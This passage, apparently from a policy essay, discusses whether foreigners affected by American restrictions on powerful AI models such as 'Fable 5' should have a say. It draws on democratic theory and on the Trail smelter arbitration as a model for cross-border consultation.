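Bostrom's system would need to cover every country, since an attacker could otherwise operate from one that didn't take part. But American voters have no authority over a farmer in Malawi. The June export order had this problem on a small scale, because it took Fable 5 away from people in Toronto and London who couldn't vote against the officials responsible.

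Democratic theorists disagree about who should have a say in such cases. Robert Goodin would include everyone a decision might affect, which means the whole world if a technology could kill anybody. It is hard to see how eight billion people could vote on every model. Arash Abizadeh would include the people a state coerces, even if they are foreigners. On that view, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who lost access to the model has a claim to take part, and the farmer doesn't, even though a careless launch could kill her too. It would be odd to give her no protection because the state doesn't coerce her.

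People can have some protection without a vote. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington state. The farmers couldn't vote in Canada, but the two governments agreed to arbitration. Canada paid $428,000 in all, and the tribunal made the smelter limit its emissions. A 1991 convention requires Canada and many European countries to consult people in neighbouring countries before approving projects likely to cause serious harm there. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

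A similar rule for AI would require governments to warn each other about dangerous models and let foreign experts test them. Britain's AI Security Institute could already do some of this work. But Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the secret American framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, British hospitals have to rely on the NSA's judgement about a model that might be used against them, and their own government can't check it.

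A tribunal like the one for Trail would be no use after human extinction, so other countries need a say before the launch when the risk is that large. Saunders would involve people outside the United States whenever a risk faces the whole world. A treaty that their legislatures could reject would give them more than a chance to be heard, but it would bind only the countries that joined.
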